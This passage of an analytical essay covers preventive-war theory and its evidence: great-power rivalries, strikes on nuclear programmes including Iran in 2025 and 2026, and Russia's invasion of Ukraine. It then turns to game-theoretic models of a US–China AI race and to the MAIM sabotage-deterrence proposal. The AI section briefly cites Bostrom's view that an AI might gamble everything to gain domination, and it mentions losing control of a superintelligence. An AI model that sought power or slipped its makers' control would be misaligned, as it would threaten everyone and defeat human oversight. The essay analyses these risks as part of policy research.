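If the models are right, states should attack more often when they expect a rival to become much stronger. The best-known evidence about great powers comes from the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison, who calls the danger the "Thucydides Trap". The Greek historian Thucydides blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on the rise of Athens and the fear it caused in Sparta.

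### Sixteen rivalries between great powers

Allison's *Destined for War* (2017) relies on the Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, a list of sixteen rivalries since the late fifteenth century in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve ended in war. The exceptions were Spain's challenge to Portugal in the 1490s, the United States' challenge to Britain in the early twentieth century, the Cold War, and Germany's growing influence in Europe since 1990.

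The 75 per cent rate of war in the sixteen cases is a poor estimate of the chance of war between the United States and China. Even if the cases were independent and chosen at random, they would be consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 48 and 93 per cent. They are not independent, since the Habsburgs appear in three of the first four. The only two cases since 1945 both stayed peaceful, possibly because of nuclear weapons.

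The choice of cases is also disputed. According to the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology*, the researchers searched standard histories for every rivalry between a rising and a ruling power since 1500, and counted a conflict as a war if it killed at least 1,000 people a year. They argue that a list of every case avoids selection bias, but acknowledge that there is no agreed measure of national power. A replication project at New York University objects that they never formally defined "rising" and "ruling". Hanania's *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics* makes the same objection and adds that the list suffers from selection bias and leaves out other causes of war. A rivalry that faded peacefully gives historians less to explain, so a search through their books will probably miss more peaceful cases than violent ones.

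The list also has no comparison group. European great powers fought often in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, so measuring the effect of power shifts requires knowing how often these states fought when power was not shifting. Long rivalries also make the count harder to interpret. The Ottoman–Habsburg case, for example, covers wars from 1526 to 1699 but counts once. Only six of the 95 wars between states since 1816 meet the project's criteria, so most of those wars arose in other circumstances.

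In Fearon's model of commitment problems, a declining state may attack because it expects to be weaker later. Francis I of France behaved this way. After Charles of Spain became Holy Roman emperor in 1519, Francis feared encirclement and urged his allies to invade Charles's lands. But in 1630 Sweden, the rising power, attacked the Habsburgs, partly because of Habsburg plans for a Baltic fleet. Allison also counts Japan as the rising power in its rivalry with the United States, yet Japan attacked in 1941 partly because an oil embargo and American shipbuilding would soon worsen its chances. A state can rise for decades and still expect to decline over the next two years, which is the period that matters most for a preventive war.

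In the first peaceful case, Spain and Portugal divided the lands outside Europe between them in 1494, and the agreement held even after Portugal learned that Spain had much the better share in the Americas. Neither country could easily afford another war. The pope was also something close to an enforcer, because he could excommunicate a king who broke the settlement, and both kings depended on the Church for their legitimacy.

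### Statistical tests

A better test compares pairs of states that faced a shift in power with pairs that did not. Lemke (2003), in *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, ran the first general test of this kind. Using a measurable definition of the preventive motive, he found that it was often present when wars were fought but had no consistent effect on the probability of war. This can happen if the motive is also common between states that stay at peace.

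Leaders act on the power they expect a rival to have, which data on past power do not record. Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, therefore built a statistical model to forecast each state's future power. They found that when a rival's expected chance of winning a future war rose, a state became more likely to start a war against it.

This result is the best statistical support for the theory's main prediction, but it uses forecasts made from data as a substitute for what leaders believed. Leaders' beliefs can be far from the truth, as they were about the first Soviet bomb. The result also does not show that a commitment problem caused the wars. Leaders who expect a rival to grow stronger might attack because they hate or distrust it, without considering whether it could keep a promise.

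*Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022) presents a model in which unlikely but extreme shifts in power are more dangerous than likely but moderate ones. Bas and Coe's model gives a similar result. With the numbers used for it above, a declining state would tolerate a 30 per cent chance each period that its rival's probability of winning jumps from 0.3 to 0.6, but would attack if there were a 15 per cent chance of a jump from 0.3 to 0.9, although the average increase is the same. The 2022 article does not test this prediction against history. Its evidence extends Lemke's study of pairs of major powers from 1816 to 1992 and concerns a different prediction, that higher interest on government debt makes war more likely.

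Levy argues that a limited shift is most likely to provoke an attack when it crosses a threshold, such as a state's first nuclear weapon. Debs and Monteiro argue that economic growth seldom produces such an abrupt change.

In *Unfair Fights*, Schub (2017) tested the theory on rivals that were seeking nuclear weapons. He found that the risk of a preventive conflict was greatest when a dominant power faced a rising state that was still weak in conventional forces. The risk was not especially high when the two states were nearly equal, the situation Organski and Allison considered so dangerous. One reason is that a war against a weak state does the dominant power less harm and has a more certain result. If Schub is right, America's relationship with China resembles the most dangerous cases less than its relationship with Iraq did.

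### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Nuclear programmes are the closest historical match to the sudden power shift in the models. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities in states without nuclear weapons. Most took place during wars that had already begun, which makes them weak tests of a theory about why wars start. British commandos and Allied bombers attacked a heavy water plant in occupied Norway, Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished power station at Bushehr in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi sites in 1991.

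Fuhrmann and Kreps (*Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, 2012) found only two peacetime strikes in the seventy years after 1941, both by Israel. They evidently treated the American missile attack on an Iraqi enrichment plant in 1993 as part of the conflict left over from the Gulf War. Governments considered attacking much more often than they attacked. The table lists some of the cases in Fuhrmann's survey.

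| Date | Possible attacker | Target | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Egypt | Israel | Planned to destroy the Dimona reactor; did not attack it |
| 1969 | Soviet Union | China, already nuclear-armed | Seriously considered a strike; did not attack |
| 1970s | Soviet Union | South Africa | Asked for American help; did not get it |
| 1981 | Israel | Iraq | Destroyed the Osirak reactor |
| 1982–87 | India | Pakistan | Approved a strike, then called it off |
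| 1994 | United States | North Korea | Prepared to risk war, then made a deal |
| 2007 | Israel | Syria | Destroyed the al-Kibar reactor |

Several potential targets that were never attacked, including Pakistan and North Korea, later tested nuclear weapons. Their rivals accepted large shifts in power without going to war to stop them, as the United States had with China in 1964.

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) examines every known case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another's nuclear programme. Both were more likely if the two states had a history of violent conflict or the target state had an authoritarian government. Other researchers later reproduced the estimate for past conflict using the original data and code, which confirms the calculation but not the choice of cases.

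An early version of the study also found no sign that fear of retaliation or foreign condemnation held states back. Yet Fuhrmann's survey describes governments that decided against attacking for these reasons. American officials thought the consequences of attacking China or North Korea would be too severe. Indian officials feared condemnation if they bombed Pakistan. In 2007 President George W. Bush refused an Israeli request to bomb the Syrian reactor because he expected "severe blowback", though he thought the mission would be easy. The difference may arise because the study counts considering an attack together with carrying one out, and a government that fears the consequences may still draw up plans it never uses.

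The importance of past conflict and type of government is hard to reconcile with Fearon's version of the theory, in which the declining state faces no later attack. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, did fear one, and said after the 1981 strike that Iraq would have built several bombs and that another Holocaust would have followed. Britain was gaining the same kind of weapon in the early 1950s, but the United States did not consider bombing British nuclear plants because it did not expect Britain to use the weapon against America.

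### What the Osirak strike did

France had supplied Iraq's Osirak reactor for peaceful research, and international inspectors monitored it. Israel bombed it on 7 June 1981, before it began operating. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, according to Fuhrmann, and did not lead to a wider war. France then refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme any further.

In *The Begin Doctrine*, Israel's Institute for National Security Studies argues that the attacks of 1981 and 2007 delayed the Iraqi and Syrian nuclear programmes far longer than technical problems would have done. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), doubts this for Iraq, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium.

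Iraqi sources that became available later suggest that the attack on Osirak had mixed effects. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), found that Iraq had no dedicated weapons programme before the attack and began a secret one because of it. The attack also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. The programme was very inefficient, but ten years later Iraq was still close to being able to build a bomb.

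If she is right, the strike destroyed a reactor but made Iraq a more determined rival. That is a serious problem for Powell's condition, which assumes that fighting ends the power shift. Israel's attack postponed the shift and made it harder to see. The 1991 war and the inspections that followed stopped Iraq's programme, and nobody in 1981 could have counted on either. Syria's programme did not recover in the same way, but it had depended on North Korean help, and Syria's civil war began in 2011, so it is hard to know how much of the delay the Israeli strike caused.

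### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Before the strikes on Iran, some analysts used Osirak as a warning. Messmer (2024), in *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran's nuclear programme*, thought it showed the danger of miscalculation. In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps had judged an attack on Iran unlikely because Iran and Israel had never fought directly, but by late 2024 the two countries had exchanged direct attacks. Fuhrmann and Kreps also thought an attack was unlikely to work, because Iran had spread its programme over many sites, might have others that nobody knew about, and had the experts to rebuild.

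Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, hitting nuclear sites, missile forces, commanders and scientists. The United States joined on 22 June with strikes on three nuclear sites, and a ceasefire followed two days later. Israel's main stated motive was preventive. Its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that Iran could build a nuclear weapon within months, and he also cited its growing missile production. American intelligence officials had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a weapon. Israel also had reason to think its opportunity was temporary, because earlier fighting had damaged Iran's air defences and weakened Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon.

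The attack on Iran does not fit Debs and Monteiro's model, which predicts no war over a visible programme. Iran had enriched uranium close to weapons grade for four years while inspectors reported on its progress. It may have doubted that anyone would attack, or thought it was safe as long as it stopped short of a bomb.

The United States also had a commitment problem. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in return for relief from sanctions, but the United States left the agreement in 2018 while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. This gave Iran good reason to doubt any new American promise. Israel also attacked two days before Iran and the United States were due to hold another round of talks, and President Trump wrote publicly about changing Iran's government, an aim that has little to do with delaying a bomb.

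The American strikes, which included 14 very large bunker-busting bombs, reportedly did significant damage. But the Union of Concerned Scientists noted that nobody had established whether the nuclear material was still at the sites when they were hit, or whether Iran could recover it. An early American intelligence assessment reportedly estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by only a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated one to two years.

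Whether a preventive strike is worthwhile depends largely on how long it delays the rival's weapon. Suppose a rival's bomb would bring a steady loss from the day it is finished, and the attacker discounts the future by 10 per cent a year. A delay of three months reduces the present value of that loss by less than 3 per cent, a delay of two years by 19 per cent, and a delay of ten years by 65 per cent. A strike that gains a few months is therefore rational only if it does the attacker very little harm or brings some other benefit.

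On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again, eight months after the ceasefire. Michael Eisenstadt, an analyst at the Washington Institute, had expected Iran to rebuild after a strike, probably in buried sites, and thought further attacks might be necessary for years. The second war is consistent with that forecast, and stopping Iran from rebuilding would be a preventive aim. But the timing alone does not show whether the two countries attacked for that reason or to weaken or replace Iran's government.

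Iraq, Syria and Iran were all much weaker than their attackers and had no nuclear weapons. Some American officials wanted to attack the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and Soviet leaders seriously considered striking China in 1969, but neither country attacked. The only attack on a nuclear-armed state's programme in Fuhrmann's survey came during a war, when Iraq fired missiles at Dimona in 1991 and missed. The record is therefore good evidence that strong states sometimes use force to stop weak ones from catching up, but there is very little evidence that they do this to each other.

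### The model in a laboratory

The effect of a power shift is hard to isolate in historical cases because they differ in so many other ways. *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley 2011) tested Fearon's model directly with 72 students who played for money. The first player offered the second player a share of a prize worth 1, and the second player accepted or rejected it. Rejection cost both players 0.2 and led to a lottery for the whole prize, which the winner kept for the rest of the game. The first player's chance of winning the lottery rose from 0.3 in the first round to 0.7 in all later rounds.

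Tingley varied the chance that the game would continue after each round, which represents δ. When this chance is 0.7, Fearon's condition holds, and the second player should reject every offer in the first round. When it is 0.3, the first player should offer 0.73 and the second should accept.

When the students first played, they rejected 54 per cent of offers with the longer expected future and 55 per cent with the shorter one. Once they had experience, the rates were 63 and 51 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was much clearer among offers of at least 0.7, which a player facing the shorter future had most reason to accept. Students rejected 61 per cent of these with the longer future and 35 per cent with the shorter one.

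The results support the prediction that a longer future makes this kind of bargaining harder, but the model predicted rejection rates of 100 per cent when the future was long and zero when it was short. Many students rejected offers even when peace should have been easy, in part because the average offer was only 0.63. The clearest comparison is less reliable than the overall one because Tingley assigned the length of the future at random, but the players chose the offers. Players' behaviour moved closer to the prediction as they gained experience, so the model might be more accurate for professional negotiators. But the students learned by playing against one opponent after another, and leaders rarely face the same power shift twice.

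### Russia and Ukraine

Scholars disagree about whether a shift in power explains Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Russia was far stronger than Ukraine, but Ukraine's army had improved since 2014 and its military ties with NATO were growing. Posen (2025) argues in *Putin's Preventive War* that Russian leaders had reason to think force would become harder to use over time. He quotes NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, who said that Putin "went to war to prevent NATO, more NATO, close to his borders".

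On this account, each side doubted the other's promises. Ukraine and its Western partners could not easily guarantee permanent limits on their cooperation. Russia could not credibly promise to demand nothing more after a concession, since it had recognised Ukraine's borders in 1994 and then seized Crimea in 2014. But an alliance can grow without war, as in 1990, when the Soviet Union accepted a united Germany in NATO in return for concessions that included large loans.

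Putin had other motives too. In 2021 he published an essay claiming that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, and Russia later annexed Ukrainian territory, which it would not have needed to do if its only aim were to keep NATO away. Russia did not attack Finland when it joined NATO in 2023, although this more than doubled the alliance's land border with Russia. Posen accepts that historians will debate whether strategy, nationalist ideology or both best explain the war.

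Misjudgement also mattered. *Why Ukraine Shouldn't Negotiate with Putin* argues that Putin had flawed information about his own forces and about the Ukrainians' will to resist. This is compatible with a preventive motive, and the two can reinforce each other. By Powell's rule, the less damage leaders expect from a war, the smaller the shift that makes it unavoidable. A leader who expects to win in a few days may therefore attack over a shift too small to justify the war that follows.

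Wolford (2024), in *The bargaining framework and Russia's invasion of Ukraine*, separates explanations based on costly war from explanations based on costly peace. Costly-war explanations address why two states failed to reach a deal that would have spared them the waste of fighting. Costly-peace explanations address whether keeping the peace had become worse than fighting for one of them, as in Powell's example of deterrence that costs more than war. Fear of a stronger Ukraine belongs to the first group. If Putin could not accept an independent Ukraine at all, the war probably did not require a commitment problem.

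### Beliefs, errors and domestic politics

Critics of rationalist explanations doubt that governments calculate as these models require. In *Rationalist Explanations for War?* (2000), the political scientist Jonathan Kirshner rejected Fearon's assumption that rational leaders with the same information would agree about who is likely to win. Experts who have read the same evidence disagree about much simpler matters than wars. They should disagree even more about how strong a rival will be in ten years, so the size of the power shift is partly a matter of opinion. In his criticism of the rationalist account of Iraq, Lake goes further and points to self-deception as well as honest disagreement.

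The results of wars give the critics some support. Dan Lindley and Ryan Schildkraut found that the states that started wars won 55 per cent of the 79 large wars between 1815 and 1991, 43 per cent of the 47 since 1900, and 33 per cent of the 23 since 1945. They conclude that miscalculation has become more common.

A rationalist can reply that a low success rate does not prove that attacking was a mistake. If a state has a 40 per cent chance of winning today and expects only a 10 per cent chance in five years, it may be right to fight a war that it will probably lose. But this argument applies only where the attacker faced a large shift in power, and it would take a great many such cases to explain why attackers failed to win two-thirds of the wars since 1945.

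The better reply is that the models do not require leaders to be right. A declining state that overestimates its rival's future strength will attack for the same reason as one that estimates it correctly, and the rival's promise of restraint will be just as useless. In that case misperception causes the fear, and negotiation does not relieve it because of the commitment problem. Domestic politics can enter in the same way, as in Powell's example of rival factions. Wolford values the framework partly because it rules out explanations that do not fit a particular war.

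If a commitment-problem model can assume leaders held any belief, it can be made to fit almost any attack after the fact. To avoid this, historians need evidence from before the war that leaders expected a shift in power, and that they considered a settlement and rejected it because the other side could not be held to it. Evidence that leaders expected a shift is fairly common, but evidence that they rejected a settlement for this reason is rare. Finland's refusal of Stalin's demands in 1939 is still one of the clearest examples.

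## Models of a race to build advanced AI (from 2013)

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a larger shift in power than a state's first nuclear weapon would bring. He wrote of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder "to achieve complete world domination". The United States had something like this during its atomic monopoly and did not use it to take over the world. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that an artificial system might act differently, because it might be willing to stake everything it has on an even chance of doubling it, a bet that people hesitate to take.

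Politicians and executives had talked for years about an AI race with China, but it was often unclear whether they meant more than ordinary economic competition. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, says this changed in 2024. That year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted a "decisive economic and military advantage" for whoever led in AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted a coalition of democracies to gain "robust military superiority". A commission that advises Congress on China then recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission gave no evidence that China's government was seeking AGI for this purpose.

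Researchers disagree about whether AI could give any state such a lead, but a government that believes it could may speed up its own work or attack its rival's. The reasons for these two responses differ, though people often treat them as one danger. A state races when coming first is worth more than the risks of hurrying, and it attacks when fighting now is better than any future its rival can credibly offer. A state that expects to win therefore has good reason to race and little reason to attack, while one that is hopelessly behind may have reason only to attack. Preventive-war models explain why a state would attack, but most models of an AI race explain only why it would hurry, because the players in them cannot attack each other.

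### Skill, care and enmity

In the earliest of these models, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned level of skill and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. The team with the highest skill minus care wins, and its level of care is the probability that its AI works safely. An unsafe AI causes a disaster, worth 0 to everyone. A safe AI is worth 1 to the winner. Its value to the losers falls from 1 with no enmity between the teams to 0 with full enmity, when losing is as bad as a disaster.

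Suppose two teams are bitter enemies, skill varies between 0 and 1, and neither team knows its own skill or its rival's. If a team reduces its care by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by one point. But half the time it would have won anyway, and in those cases the cut only adds a point of risk. Because winning is worth less when the AI is less likely to work, the teams stop reducing care at a level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams the risk is 80 per cent. With two teams and half as much enmity, both take full care.

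Information makes things worse. The formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Half | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak takes fewer safety precautions to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind does the same to stay ahead. This complicates the case for monitoring. In the models of secret weapons programmes, better intelligence generally reduced mistaken wars, but in an AI race it might make an attack less likely and an accident more likely.

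The percentages mean little. With full enmity, each team in the model considers a disaster that ruins everyone no worse than losing, which makes recklessness look more reasonable than it would be for most governments. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity through joint projects and shared discoveries, but note that secrecy about skill would make trust harder to build.

### When racing is a prisoner's dilemma

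In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither raced. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, worked out when this describes two states seeking AGI. Each state chooses a careful pace or a fast one. Coming first is worth A and coming second is worth B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one hurries, the careful state's chance falls to x, which is less than 0.5. If either state hurries, both pay a cost c for the added danger. (In this model c has nothing to do with the cost of war.)

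When both are careful, each can expect 0.5A + 0.5B. A state that hurries alone can expect (1 − x)A + xB − c. The second amount is larger if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If the rival hurries, the state loses c whether or not it hurries too. Hurrying then raises its payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is positive if A is larger than B. So when the condition holds, both states hurry, and each is worse off by c than if neither had.

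Let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.25. The left side of the condition is then 0.25 × 80 = 20.

| What the state and its rival do | State's payoff if c is 10 | State's payoff if c is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 60 | 60 |
| Only the state hurries | 70 | 50 |
| Only the rival hurries | 30 | 10 |
| Both hurry | 50 | 30 |

With a shared loss of 10, this is a prisoner's dilemma. With a loss of 30, a state prefers to be careful if its rival is careful, and to hurry if its rival hurries. Both outcomes are then stable, but the states do better when both are careful. With these numbers, a state should be careful only if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its rival will be.

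This result depends heavily on the assumption that two hurried projects are no more dangerous than one. If a second hurried project doubled the shared loss from 30 to 60, a state whose rival was hurrying would get 0 by hurrying too and 10 by staying careful, so it would stay careful.

Abraham and colleagues also model a race of many rounds, with AGI arriving at random in one of them. In many repeated games, players cooperate because they can punish a cheat later, but here AGI ends the game. When each state chooses one pace and keeps to it, cooperation depends partly on what each pace earns before AGI arrives. In the example with a shared cost of 10, if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each round, careful development must earn at least 1.1 more per round than being the only state to hurry. If the chance is 50 per cent, it must earn at least 10 more. Restraint therefore becomes harder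 to sustain as AGI gets closer. It is also unclear why careful work would earn more before then, since faster progress usually brings better products sooner.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND study, lets the two states harm each other. They would grow fastest by cooperating, but in a single round each does better by sabotaging the other. Root then adds repeated rounds, pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that AGI might produce, each of which makes the rivalry more dangerous. Once the model includes dangers that both states share, such as misuse or AI with the wrong goals, they may be able to cooperate to stop the technology from spreading. Repetition helps under some conditions in the 2025 model but does harm in Root's, so whether a long rivalry would calm the two states depends on what they can do to each other during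 it.

### When a worse disaster does not deter

Root expects shared danger to help, but Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, argues that it may make no difference. Suppose a safe AGI is worth 100 to the state that deploys it first and nothing to the other. Deploying it costs 10, and there is a 60 per cent chance that it is safe. If it is unsafe, each state loses 200. The first to deploy can then expect −30 (60 − 80 − 10), and the other −80. Both would prefer that nobody deployed, but a state that is sure its rival is about to deploy does better to go first.

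If a disaster cost each state 2,000 instead, the payoffs would be −750 and −800, and going first would still be better by 50. The cost of disaster cancels out because both states bear it no matter which one deploys. Tan's "suicide region" is the range in which states deploy even though they expect to lose from doing so. With a disaster cost of 200, the region covers any prize worth between about 17 and 150.

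In Tan's model, a rival's mistake with AGI would hurt a state as much as its own would, so holding back does not protect it. Under nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a state that decides against a first strike can expect to avoid the war, so a more destructive war gives it more reason to hold back.

Fear of disaster can speed up the race. If a state believes its own AGI would be safe 60 per cent of the time and its rival's only 50 per cent, going first also reduces the risk of disaster by ten percentage points. That reduction is worth 20 if a disaster would mean a loss of 200, and 200 if it would mean a loss of 2,000. The state most worried about disaster may therefore be in the greatest hurry. For similar reasons, Tan doubts that a limited AI accident would slow the race unless it led governments to change what the winner and loser would get.

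The argument is weakened because its calculation compares only going first with going second. A state that expected its rival to wait would get 0 by waiting too, which is better than −30, and the extra time might make AGI safer. States in the suicide region therefore rush because each expects the other to. Tan agrees that the leader could slow down if it had reliable proof that its rival was far from AGI. But a state that learned its rival was almost finished might respond by deploying an unsafe system.

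Sharing the prize would help in both models. If coming second were worth 70 instead of 20 in the RAND example, the gain from hurrying would fall from 20 to 7.5, less than the shared loss of 10, and the prisoner's dilemma would disappear. In Tan's model, an equal split removes the incentive to go first. But the winner would have to keep its promise to share after it no longer needed the loser's consent. The rising state has the same commitment problem, which suggests that states race, as well as attack, partly because they can't make binding promises. Tan also proposes making whoever deploys first pay for any disaster. In a race where the winner takes everything, the liability would have to be as large as the disaster, and no court could collect it from a great power.

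### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) connect racing with attack. They ask what else would be true if the assumptions behind the case for an American race to superintelligence were correct.

The case needs two main assumptions. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. According to the argument, it would have to bring a sudden leap in power and overcome a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. If progress were gradual, other states could keep up or interfere in time. The second assumption is that governments are rational, care most about survival and understand what superintelligence would mean.

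If both are true, China or Russia would see an American project as a threat to its survival. Either might attack the data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. A nuclear war would be as bad for the attacker as losing the race, but the attacker might expect a cyberattack or a limited conventional strike not to escalate.

Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the United States to race without much risk of war. Its rivals might not understand the stakes, but then there would be no rival to race against. The project might stay secret, but Katzke and Futerman think this unlikely because it would need enormous data centres. Or its rivals might expect to win, but that requires a race so close that nobody has time to spare for safety. Better security would help stop rivals from stealing the research and erasing the United States' lead, but it would also give them more reason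 to attack.

This is a sound application of preventive-war theory, but it shares the theory's main weakness, which is that there is little evidence that great powers attack each other to stop a power shift. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which states that had fallen behind in AI regularly started direct military conflict, but the players were not risking their own cities. Their argument is strongest where a government believes that an attack would do little damage, because under Powell's condition even a modest shift in power could then be large enough to cause war.

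They add that winning might also be disastrous. An AI that could defeat any army would be extremely dangerous if its makers lost control of it, and a race leaves little time to learn how to control it. Even if it obeyed its makers, the few people in charge of it would have overwhelming power over their fellow citizens.

They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers restraint as long as it expects the other to show restraint too. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the last two.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. The RAND example is also a trust dilemma, but there the chance must be more than two-thirds. How good verification must be therefore depends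 on the payoffs, which nobody knows.

### What supporters of racing can answer

The race is a trust dilemma only if governments think superintelligence is dangerous enough. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calculates the threshold. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a state will prefer mutual restraint to racing alone once the risk of disaster exceeds 10 per cent. If a disaster is only as bad as winning is good, the risk must exceed 50 per cent. A government that trusts its engineers to keep the risk below the threshold could accept this reasoning and still want to race.

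Supporters of racing can also answer that a state might gain by cheating. The dangers described in *The Manhattan Trap* come largely from haste and from the rival's response. A state that secretly broke an agreement would face much less of both, since nobody would be racing against it or preparing to attack. It could take its time over safety and still gain the advantage. Racing alone could then be worth more than mutual restraint, so trust would not be enough to sustain the agreement. States would also have to detect a secret project early and be willing to act, as in Debs and Monteiro's model of nuclear programmes.

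Katzke and Futerman reply that superintelligence would be hard to build in secret and that verification would not need to be perfect. In their example, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. If it does not build one, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will, which it considers just as bad, so it builds. If an agreement reduced the Chinese risk to 5 per cent, the United States would face less risk by holding back. This is a good argument for seeking an agreement, but it does not show that an agreement would need little enforcement, which they also claim.

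In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues instead that faster development of AGI could make relations between the powers more stable. For example, early results might show that AGI gives nobody a decisive advantage, which would remove a reason to attack. But if they showed that it does give one side such an advantage, faster development would leave less time to negotiate.

### Slowing a rival without fighting

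A state that fears its rival's progress can also try to slow it down, for example with economic restrictions. In *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, Liu and Wen (2021) show how a related kind of restriction can prevent a war. They mainly had trade wars in mind, but their model also covers military wars. In the model, the rising state can keep a trade barrier that shrinks the market the two states are competing over. The rising state removes the barrier after the power shift if the two remain at peace, but the barrier stays for good if they fight.

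In the earlier example of Fearon's model, the declining state could expect 6 from fighting at once and at most 4.6 from accepting a deal, so it attacked. If a barrier cuts the value of the market by 30 per cent, fighting is worth 0.7 × 7 − 1 = 3.9. Accepting a deal is worth up to 4.3, with 0.7 from the current period and 3.6 from later ones, so the declining state prefers peace. Both sides lose some trade, but they would lose more from a war.

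American export controls on advanced chips differ from this barrier because the state that fears decline imposes them, and it does so to slow its rival's rise. Liu and Wen mention a closer match, a 2021 model by Schram in which a declining state avoids full-scale war by using low-level conflict to slow the power shift. In Fearon's example, controls that kept the rising state's later chance of winning at 0.34 instead of 0.5 would remove the reason to attack. If a breakthrough comes by chance, as in Bas and Coe's first model, controls would remove that reason just by making the breakthrough unlikely enough in each period.

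Controls can also give the other side a reason to fight. A country that expects restrictions to weaken it is the declining state for the next few years, as Japan was under the oil embargo of 1941. Chip controls are much milder, since China can keep its economy and armed forces running without the newest chips. But they encourage China to build its own chip industry, and the more it succeeds, the less the controls can slow China down.

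The United States introduced broad export controls on advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them in October 2022, and tightened them in 2023 and 2024. Officials presented the controls mainly as a way to keep the technology from China's armed forces, not as an alternative to war. The policy loosened in December 2025, when President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. The offer excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to review applications to export H200-class chips case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Supporters of the sales argued that Chinese companies that relied on American chips would have less reason to develop their own. If they are right, selling some chips now could preserve American leverage for longer, but it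 would also give Chinese developers more computing power.

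## Threatening sabotage to prevent AI dominance (2025)

Export controls slow a rival without attacking it. In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, proposed a harsher method in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that states can deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close to it. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could still retaliate.

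### The proposal

A state that builds superintelligence may be able to dominate all others if it keeps control of the AI, and may endanger everyone if it loses control. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang conclude that no rival great power would wait to see which happens. It would try to disrupt the project, secretly at first, and might escalate to overt cyberattacks or military strikes on data centres. A government that expects this response has less reason to start such a project.

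They believe this already describes the situation, because great powers have the motive and the means to disrupt each other's projects. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) note that the largest data centres are hard to put underground and that most AI companies have lax security. A powerful state could also block the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

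The threat of sabotage is mainly meant to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. Research would then move at machine speed, so a lead of a few months could grow too large for anyone to close.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that fear of a rival's project could lead to hasty or mistaken attacks. To reduce this risk, they want states to tell each other which projects they would attack and to establish a ladder of responses, starting with mild ones. The original paper also recommends building data centres far from cities and developing inspections, so that a rival does not mistake a data centre running chatbots for a bid for superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to need MAIM only for some years, until they can verify limits on each other's AI.

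### A cheap attack with an expensive risk

MAIM relies on the same effect as Debs and Monteiro's model, in which the threat of attack deters a weapons programme that a rival can see. For the threat to work, a rival must be able to see the AI project, stop it, and keep the fight from becoming a war. Such an attack is preventive, since the state with the project is not about to attack anyone, though Hendrycks and Khoja call it pre-emptive.

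Suppose a state sees a 40 per cent chance that a rival's project will bring dominance, which would mean a loss of 100 for the state. Waiting has an expected loss of 40. An all-out war would stop the project but would also mean a loss of 100, so the state should not start one. Sabotage that involves a loss of 2 and halves the project's chance of success would reduce the total expected loss to 22, so it looks much better than war or waiting.

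But the rival may retaliate. If sabotage leads to all-out war with probability e, the expected loss is 22 + 80e, which is less than 40 only if e is below 22.5 per cent. This limit depends on how well the sabotage works and how bad the war would be.

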